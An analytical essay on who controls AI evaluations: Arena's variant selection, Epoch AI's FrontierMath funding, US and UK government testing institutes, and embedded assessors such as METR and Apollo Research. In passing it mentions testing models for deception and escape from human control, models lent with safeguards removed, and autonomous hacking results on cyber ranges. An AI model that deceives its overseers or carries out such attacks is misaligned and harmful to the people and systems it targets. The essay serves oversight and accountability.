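The argument over data shares is mostly about which models count as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put the share at 40.9%. In the paper, Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and count models with only downloadable weights separately. The two groups together make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

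Arena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve its users' experience. This makes sense for a website that needs visitors, but giving more battles to models with uncertain scores would be better for measurement. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena's own organisers had once proposed this.

Arena objected that the training experiment relied on ArenaHard, which has only 500 questions and an AI judge and is therefore weak evidence of how real visitors would vote. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the main leaderboard. But a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of data, so the size of the benefit on Arena remains uncertain.

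### How much does picking the best variant help?

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants of a model. Each score is the variant's true strength plus a random error, because only a limited number of visitors have voted on it. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, one variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2σ too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is:

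1 − 0.977²⁷ ≈ 47%

If a developer tests 27 equally strong variants and publishes only the best score, that score is on average about 2σ above the variants' true strength.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues allows a rough estimate of σ. They entered the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena, and it scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, σ is about 10 points, so the best of 27 variants would score about 20 points too high. An extra 20 points raises the expected share of battles won against an equal opponent only from 50% to 53%, but it can move a model several places in a crowded ranking. The two identical entries were only 17 points apart, and four other models ranked between them.

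Arena pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical entries overlap, so the difference between their scores is noise. But a developer that can enter many variants and discard the low scores benefits from this kind of noise.

Arena was right to reject the gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants that Singh and colleagues reported in a summary of their simulations. Their main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. If ten variants are equally good, the highest score among them is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, so a gain of 100 points would require a standard deviation of 65 points. As Arena noted, the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation themselves. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations too high, so Arena's estimate implies a standard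 deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for a model with that many votes.

The gain also shrinks after release, because new votes are not selected. If Arena counts all votes equally and a model gets as many votes after release as before, an inflation of 20 points falls to 10. If it gets three times as many votes after release as before, the inflation falls to 5.

Real variants differ in quality as well as luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Arena argues that it is good if a leaderboard helps developers find their best model. This defence is fair if the public gets the same model and visitors' votes are a good guide to its quality.

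Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard, where it took second place, and many users assumed it was the version they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the public version did not give the long, expressive answers with emojis that voters had seen. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons for inspection and suggested that Meta had tuned the experimental version to please voters.

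### What Arena changed

After the Llama 4 incident, Arena updated its policies. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it said it also planned to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

This kind of label addresses the right problem, but its threshold is lenient. A developer with exactly ten equally good variants would avoid the label and still gain about three quarters as much as one with 27.

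In November 2025, Arena began to show a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, so readers can see, for example, that a model in fifth place might really be third or ninth. Arena also records changes to its rankings and methods in its public *Leaderboard Changelog*, which directs readers to a separate public list of retired models.

Arena did not adopt the most important recommendation, to publish every variant's score with no option to withdraw it. According to its FAQ, a private model's score goes on the leaderboard if the model meets Arena's requirements and "the company's criteria for public release". Arena writes the rules and says they apply equally to all developers, but each developer still has a large say in which of its scores the public sees.

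One argument for this arrangement is that developers might stop testing unfinished models in public if every failure were permanently published, and visitors would then lose early access to those models. Arena could still publish how many variants were tested for each released model, which would reveal no secrets and let readers estimate the inflation.

### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath problems

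Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group that runs benchmarks and combines the results of many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It depends much less than Arena on income from the companies it tests, but it was responsible for one of the clearest disclosure failures in AI testing.

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, up from a previous best of 2%. The public learned only that day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention the company's support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that many of the mathematicians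 had not known about the funding either.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's problems. It has access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing at the time. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI admitted that it should have told the contributing mathematicians more.

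Under these terms, Epoch AI decides what to publish about the models it tests, which is an important protection. But the rules do not treat all developers alike, because only OpenAI has the answers to 250 of the problems. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but outsiders had no way to check, and until December they did not know that OpenAI had the answers.

Comparing a model's scores on the 50 problems with secret solutions and the other 250 would probably reveal whether it had memorised many solutions, but not whether it had gained only five points from them. If a model solves 25% of both sets, and the sets are equally hard, the standard error is about 3 points for the 250 problems, 6 points for the 50, and 7 points for the gap between them. OpenAI also receives the text of the 50 problems and could have mathematicians solve them.

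Epoch AI now discloses far more. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given about $48 million since 2022, over 90% of the listed total. The page also names organisations Epoch AI has worked for, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not what they paid. In 2026, this work included an audit of the data in FrontierMath for OpenAI, which had commissioned the benchmark, and an evaluation on FrontierMath of a system from OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind.

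Epoch AI says it cares deeply about full editorial independence, regardless of who funds its work. It also discloses that it invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it has a small financial interest in the industry's success.

### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models and sells the data. It usually aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release, and its Intelligence Index combines ten benchmarks. Because it runs the tests itself on already public models, developers have less opportunity to pick the best of many private scores.

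Artificial Analysis earns its income from subscriptions, which cost small organisations $417 a month per person, and from services for larger organisations, including custom benchmarking. It states in *Access the world's leading insights on AI* that developers "cannot pay for results, methodology changes, or listing". This rule addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but readers have to trust the company to follow it.

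Artificial Analysis also chooses the tests in its index. In version 4.0, it replaced three widely used tests that the best models had largely mastered. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item about the change, discloses that the AI researcher Andrew Ng has invested in the company. The change was reasonable because a test that every leading model passes cannot distinguish between them. But any choice of new tests will help some models and hurt others, and a single company makes that choice.

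The three operators compare as follows:

| | Arena | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Company with venture funding | Nonprofit | Company with outside investors |
| Income | Paid evaluations for developers and businesses | Mostly donations, some commissioned work | Subscriptions and custom services |
| Disclosure | Log of changes, part of the voting data | Names of larger donors and clients | A rule on what developers cannot buy |
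| Main concern | Developers can test many variants and publish one | OpenAI owns the main FrontierMath problems | The company alone chooses the tests in its index |

### Can competing leaderboards check one another?

One defence of private leaderboards is that no single operator has to be perfectly neutral as long as there are several. If Arena favoured a model, the model's lead there would look suspicious beside its results elsewhere. Competitors also have a reason to expose each other's faults. In September 2025, Scale AI launched a rival to Arena called SEAL Showdown. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that Showdown collects votes from more than 100 countries and can rank models by the voters' region, profession and age.

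Some evidence supports this defence. Arena announced new rules after researchers studied its data. Many of them worked at a company Arena ranks, and Arena could not have stopped them from publishing. Meta apparently tuned a model to Arena's voters, and a developer would find it harder to tune one to a variety of tests.

But one leaderboard can be used to check another only if both measure the same thing. A model may do well with Arena's voters and poorly on FrontierMath because the two tests require different skills, so a disagreement does not show that either operator broke its rules. The American and British institutes' hacking results for o1 had the same problem.

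Competition among leaderboards also gives developers another chance to select favorable results, because a company can advertise whichever leaderboard ranks its model highest. If five leaderboards measured the same skill equally well and with independent errors, the highest of the five scores would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too high, so the public would see an inflated score even if every operator followed its own rules.

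Competition does not necessarily reward the most open operator. HELM, which is fully public, no longer receives new evaluations, while Arena has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Operators that want early access to new models, or fees from the companies that make them, also have a reason to set rules those companies like.

CMIP deals with selection differently, by requiring a climate centre that enters a model to publish the results of all the DECK experiments. The makers of CanESM5, for example, could not submit its simulation of the past century and leave out the experiment that revealed its unusually high climate sensitivity. A centre can still build 27 versions of its model and enter its favourite, and centres do adjust their models before entering them. But CMIP publishes no ranking, so a centre has less to gain from choosing a lucky version.

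A single set of rules also has drawbacks. CMIP took about six months to settle its latest list of optional experiments, and an AI benchmark can become too easy in that time. One bad rule would affect every result. Leaderboards could avoid most of these problems if they kept choosing their own tasks but shared a few rules on publication. For example, they could all disclose how many variants a developer had tested, who paid for the tasks and which developers had seen the answers.

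## Neutral governance: government testers and embedded assessors

If leaderboards are to share rules on publication, somebody has to write and enforce those rules. A government body seems a natural choice because taxpayers pay its staff and it doesn't sell rankings. No AI developer controls the American or British institute, which is an advantage over some private testers. But governments have interests of their own. They want their country's companies to lead, they buy those companies' products, and they keep secrets.

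### How governments get access

Both institutes can test unreleased models only because developers agree to it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and it would need new legislation to get that power. The American centre also relies on voluntary agreements. In October 2026, US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

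Under these agreements, developers frequently give the testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Customers cannot buy these versions. A model that will help with any request is dangerous to lend, so companies probably trust a government with secure buildings more readily than a university. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

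When access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a government tester's report can refuse to share its next model, just as it can with a leaderboard operator. But in the United States, refusing may be risky. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A company that depends on such decisions has a reason to stay on good terms with the government. However, CAISI, the government's testing centre, had only a peripheral role in these decisions, and its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome.

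### From US AISI to CAISSI

The American centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Within months, it and its British counterpart published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. After the centre became CAISI in June 2025, it renegotiated both agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

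In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. Both his appointment and his removal posed a problem for neutrality, because a director may favour a tested company he comes from, and a government that removes him because of that company shows that it has its own view of it. In May, the Commerce Department took the details of the three new agreements off its website without explanation.

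The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By the end of October, the centre had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the head of NIST was its acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two unnamed former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

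Congress allocates the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year government loan, and estimates that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. A small budget limits neutrality as well as output, because a tester that cannot afford to build its own tests has to rely on somebody else's.

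For example, the centre's first chemistry benchmark, DualChem, comes from a partnership with Scale AI, which also sells testing to private companies. The government chose the subject, and Scale's staff worked with the centre on the 600 questions. This division of labour is sensible as long as the government checks the questions and interprets the results. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the interpretation has to come from the government (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

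### More than 40 evaluations, about five reports

When NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not released. It appears to have published full reports on only five:

- the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024, with UK AISI);
- OpenAI's o1 (2024, with UK AISI);
- three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025, in one report);
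- Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI;
- DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026).

If all five count towards the 40, the public has seen about one evaluation in eight. The secrecy predates the present administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

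Then even this limited publishing largely stopped. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story in which unnamed sources said officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order. In November, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

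But the pause had at least one exception. On 23 July, the centre and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, the latest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and they updated the assessment in August. The centre was publishing no reports on American models at the time.

### Testing a foreign rival

A national institute that tests a foreign model has a conflict of interest similar to OpenAI's when it tests Claude. The institute may test honestly, but it chooses the tasks, and people in its own country benefit if that model does badly.

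The results look sound. The clearest case is Kimi K3, which the two institutes tested on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks is based on a real flaw in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The hardest step is to make the flawed program run the attacker's code. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never managed this, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

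When a model fails all n tasks in a sample, a common rule of thumb is that its true success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, so its upper bound is about 7%, far below the other models' 49%. A better scaffold might have helped Kimi K3 a little, but probably not by 40 points.

The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a practice company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest models. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the ExploitBench results. The American models ran with their safeguards disabled, so refusals did not lower their scores, and Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. The institutes acknowledged as a weakness that Kimi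 K3's position in their overall ranking is based on ExploitBench alone, because the way they had to host the model limited which tests they could run.

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the American centre found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own paper, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, put the gap at three to six months. Each figure favours the side that produced it, but the two are close enough to rule out gross bias. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks. The centre's 2025 tests of DeepSeek found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, so an average that gives these subjects more weight will show a longer lag.

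The choice of questions is harder to defend as neutral. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, the centre measured how heavily the model censors its answers and how often people had downloaded it. Censorship matters to users, and NIST fairly reported that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Downloads measure commercial success, which matters more to American trade officials than to people assessing the model's safety. A Chinese institute would probably have picked other questions about American models. CMIP avoids this problem because scientists from many countries choose the experiments together.

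Selective publication is an even bigger problem. If a tester found one serious flaw in each of ten American models and five Chinese models but published only the Chinese results, readers would see five flaws in Chinese models and none in American ones. Every published result would be correct, but readers would not know that the American models were just as flawed.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two groups differently, but it justifies only delaying publication of results for American models. An American developer that hears of a flaw in private can repair it before release. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so a public warning is the main protection. The institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due to become available. Once an American developer has repaired the flaw, or decided to release the model anyway,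 there is much less reason to keep the result from the public.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which led to the pause, moved the most sensitive testing towards the intelligence services. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. NIST, the testing centre's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

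The process has several steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The agencies test the model on the classified benchmark.
3. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is above the threshold.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
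5. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement. The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be earlier than the public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. The order covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking.

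The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. It had also not disclosed the metrics or the starting date, as Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The document was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to hand over key documents anyway.

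The most careful criticism comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It objects mainly that the NSA director helps to set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Mistakes are likely near the threshold. For example, if the benchmark had 40 tasks and a model had to solve 20 to be covered, a model that could solve 55% of such tasks would still have about a one-in-five chance of falling short. An outside reviewer would ask how many tasks there are, how often the agencies repeat a test and what they do about borderline results, but nobody outside the process knows whether anyone has asked these questions.

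The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government officials keep the final decision. These centres already work on classified projects and do not depend on AI developers for money. They would probably catch many technical errors, but using them would do less to make the assessments independent of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

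That matters because the government is also a customer. Three days after the order, the president signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model has good reason to measure the model's abilities accurately, but less reason to share the results.

### How much has to be secret?

There are strong reasons to keep some of this material secret. As in other tests, private tasks and working attacks need protection. Developers who knew the NSA's threshold could also aim just below it.

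Even Ted Budd, a Republican senator who wants the centre to publish more, accepts part of this case. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he praises the NSA's expertise and warns that adversaries could steal the technology or tamper with it. He also asks the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", since open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

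DualChem is a recent example of a test with secret questions and public results. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and reported that they typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. Scale also found that models usually answered a question even when they recognised that the answer could help make something harmful. Readers have to trust Scale's grading.

The NSA could likewise publish the number of tasks, the number of models tested, how many were above the threshold and how reliable the results are. The report on Kimi K3 included hacking scores for leading American models, so the government evidently does not think every such score is too dangerous to publish, despite the objection that criminals could use even a bare score to choose which model to steal or misuse.

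### Seventeen days without access

Events in September 2026 tested more sharply how far two countries can share this work. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

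A senior American official told Politico that these were American companies and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If a new model can find unknown flaws in government software, it is reasonable to repair the software before more people get the model. The argument is weaker for models already on sale when the request became public.

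On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give the British early access. Neither company had publicly explained its role by then.

A seventeen-day interruption is short compared with a phase of CMIP, which lasts for years, but it can take up the whole period of access for a pre-deployment test. UK AISI could still test the September models after their release, but it could no longer warn the developers before release, and the public versions had their safeguards on.

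The Americans also stood to lose British testing that was finding real problems in their products and giving developers a chance to fix them. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and the American centre with none, in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. The American centre may have reported its findings privately, so the difference is weak evidence of how skilled its staff are.

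The episode exposed a weakness in any joint programme that depends on a national government's permission. UK AISI had done nothing to lose its access and had no published rule to appeal to. The same government later withdrew its request, again without publishing a rule. As long as nearly all the most capable models come from one country, that country's government can decide which foreign testers see them first, and adding member states to a testing programme would not make its access more secure.

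CMIP also depends on national governments. A government could shut down its modelling centre or keep it out of the next phase, but it could not easily withdraw data the centre had already contributed, because other countries hold copies of the archive. By contrast, an AI institute that loses access to a closed model keeps only the transcripts of its earlier tests.

Formal agreements between governments could help, for example by guaranteeing that institutes in allied countries get a model within a fixed number of days of one another. A government determined to break an agreement could still do so, but a sudden change of policy would be more embarrassing. Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem, but the strongest models' weights cannot be downloaded.

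### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, the two companies at the centre of the dispute tried a different arrangement and gave outside assessors inside access. OpenAI had let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Embedded assessors have more access than those groups, in some cases almost as much as employees, so they can learn how a company uses and supervises its models as well as what the models can do.

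Anthropic announced its version on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control, received access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four organisations:

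- METR;
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception;
- Transluce, which makes the transcript-search program Docent;
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A request for delay is weaker than a veto, but an assessor that hopes to stay may find it hard to refuse, and a report published a month after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it.

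Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison holds for what METR's staff can see, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR has no such power, and its staff can work inside Anthropic only as long as the company consents.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how redactions work in practice. The participating companies could withdraw at any point and could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, "explicitly as a notice rather than a request for approval", which protected its conclusions. But it mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to those conclusions, and it admits that some interesting details were removed without a note. An assessor could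 fix this with little effort by marking every redaction and giving the general reason for it.

Money is less of a concern for METR than for most private testers. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. This support is valuable to a small nonprofit, and a company could withdraw it. METR has also tested some models, including two from DeepSeek, without their developers' involvement, so not all of its work depends on company access.

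### Who controls what

The three questions about leaderboards have these answers for the public bodies and the embedded assessors:

| | Who writes the rules? | Do they bind every developer alike? | Who decides what the public sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | The centre, under the Commerce Department | No: American developers sign voluntary agreements, and Chinese models get tested after release | The administration |
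| Executive Order 14409 | The Treasury, NSA and CISA | Unknown, since the framework is secret; developers may decline | The same agencies and the White House |
| UK AISI | UK AISI | No: each developer decides whether to share a model | UK AISI, which needs the developers' goodwill for its next test |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | No: one company only | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
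| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI and each assessor | No: one company only, with a separate scope for each assessor | The assessors, subject to redactions and requests for delay |

Public bodies therefore improve on Arena mainly in the first column, because no developer writes their rules. None of the five arrangements binds every developer. METR's publication terms at Anthropic are more open than those of the American government's testing centre.

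The arrangements have different weak points, which gives the public some protection. The American administration can silence its own centre but has no formal say over METR's reports. Anthropic can redact a METR report but not one from UK AISI. A serious flaw would be most likely to stay hidden if Anthropic and the administration both wanted to hide it and UK AISI had not yet received the model, as could have happened in September 2026.

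METR is the only organisation with embedded staff at both companies, so it is the closest thing the industry has to a common assessor. It could ask both for the same terms: a fixed limit on delays, a mark wherever the company has removed something, and the right to report that a company has ended METR's access. Neither company could then complain that its competitor had better terms.

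## Regular assessment cycles and scores that stay comparable over time

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR identical terms, its reports would show how fast AI is changing only if METR measured the same things each time. A regular assessment cycle makes this possible. It has three properties:

- the organisers announce the rounds in advance;
- every round repeats a core of the same tests under the same conditions;
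- somebody brings the results together at the end of the round.

CMIP's phases follow a published plan, every model runs the DECK, and the IPCC draws on the results in its reports. Experiments in the DECK can be extended and still be compared with earlier phases. CMIP7 recommends running the quadrupled carbon dioxide experiment for 300 years, and scientists can use the first 150 years to repeat the older calculation on newer models. The DECK's simulation of the past has changed more, because it now ends seven years later than in CMIP6 and uses revised data on volcanoes, sunlight and land use (Dunne et al.), so some of the difference between the two phases' results will come from the inputs.

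Most AI testing follows one of two other patterns. In the first, testers wait for a developer to release a model, as the American and British institutes did with o1. The developer then sets the timing, and models that arrive when the testers are busy may get no result. METR tries to measure notable releases but warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a result included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

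Other testers update a leaderboard continuously, as Arena does. Readers always get a current ranking, but they need dated copies to see the ranking from two years ago, and the scale may have shifted since. Both approaches produce results sooner than a regular cycle would, which matters when models improve within months, but neither commits testers to running the same test again.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

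Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard for models with downloadable weights. Fourrier, who leads the company's evaluation work, says the leaderboard evaluated 11,000 models over two years, far more than any other effort described so far.

In 2024, Hugging Face replaced the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard because models had reached a plateau on the old ones, according to PulseAugur's *HuggingFace updates OpenLLM Leaderboard with new benchmarks to better evaluate models*. The six new tests included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and scores dropped considerably. If a model scored 70% on the old tests and its successor scored 35% on the new ones, a reader could not tell from these figures whether the successor was better or worse.

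The damage was repairable because anyone with enough computing power can run an old open model on new tests. The original results are also still available in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*. If the leaderboard had covered closed models, the old versions would have had to be run on the new tests before the companies withdrew them.

A change in scoring can make results hard to compare even when the questions stay the same. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face discovered in February 2025 that its software had rejected some correct answers to a mathematics test, MATH-Hard, because of their format. It re-evaluated 3,751 submissions. The average score on the test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. If Hugging Face had corrected the software only for new submissions, the change would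 have made later models look slightly better at mathematics relative to earlier ones.

The leaderboard closed a month later. In a post on the platform, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended a range of other leaderboards, beginning with Chatbot Arena. Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, so it could not continue the closed leaderboard's series of scores.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

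UK AISI tests hacking on simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, The Last Ones. It has since built a series of harder ones. These are the main results, all from tests of what the models can do without human help:

| Network | Design | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
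| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

The figures for the first two networks come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's chief executive wrote that he and his colleagues had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

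Hacking ability clearly rose a great deal between April and December, but the table does not show by how much, because no model appears both in the first two rows and in the last. Even if UK AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol or one of the Astra models on The Last Ones, the result would not link the two tests well, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and the two Astra models always did. A score of zero or 100% does not show how far a test's difficulty is from the model's ability. A good link requires a model that succeeds some of the time on both tests.

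For the same reason, the success rates do not show whether one Astra model is better than the other. A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20. Time and cost are more informative. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. UK AISI could keep using Zero Energy to measure how cheaply a model breaks in, even after every new model can do it.

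The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more access at the start than intended. The institute would have to decide whether to repair the error before testing later models. If it does, those models will face a harder test, but it could also run the repaired version on GPT-6.2 Astra to measure how much the error had helped.

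### Linking scores from different tests

Statisticians can put models that took different tests on one scale if enough other models took both. Epoch AI does this for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula is the Rasch model with whole benchmarks in place of single questions and one more parameter:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

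C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty.

Suppose there are an old test and a new one, both with a slope of 0.1, and only model B took both:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | Not tested | 73% |

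Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model that scores p and the test it took:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

The starting point of the scale is arbitrary, so let model A have a capability of 130. The rest follows in four steps:

1. A scores 50% on the old test, so that test's difficulty is also 130.
2. B scores 88% on it. ln(0.88 / 0.12) / 0.1 is about 20, so B's capability is 150.
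3. B scores 27% on the new test. ln(0.27 / 0.73) / 0.1 is about −10, so B is 10 points below the test, and its difficulty is 160.
4. C scores 73% on the new test, which puts it 10 points above, at 170.

C is therefore 40 points ahead of A, although they never took the same test. The formula predicts that C would score about 98% on the old test.

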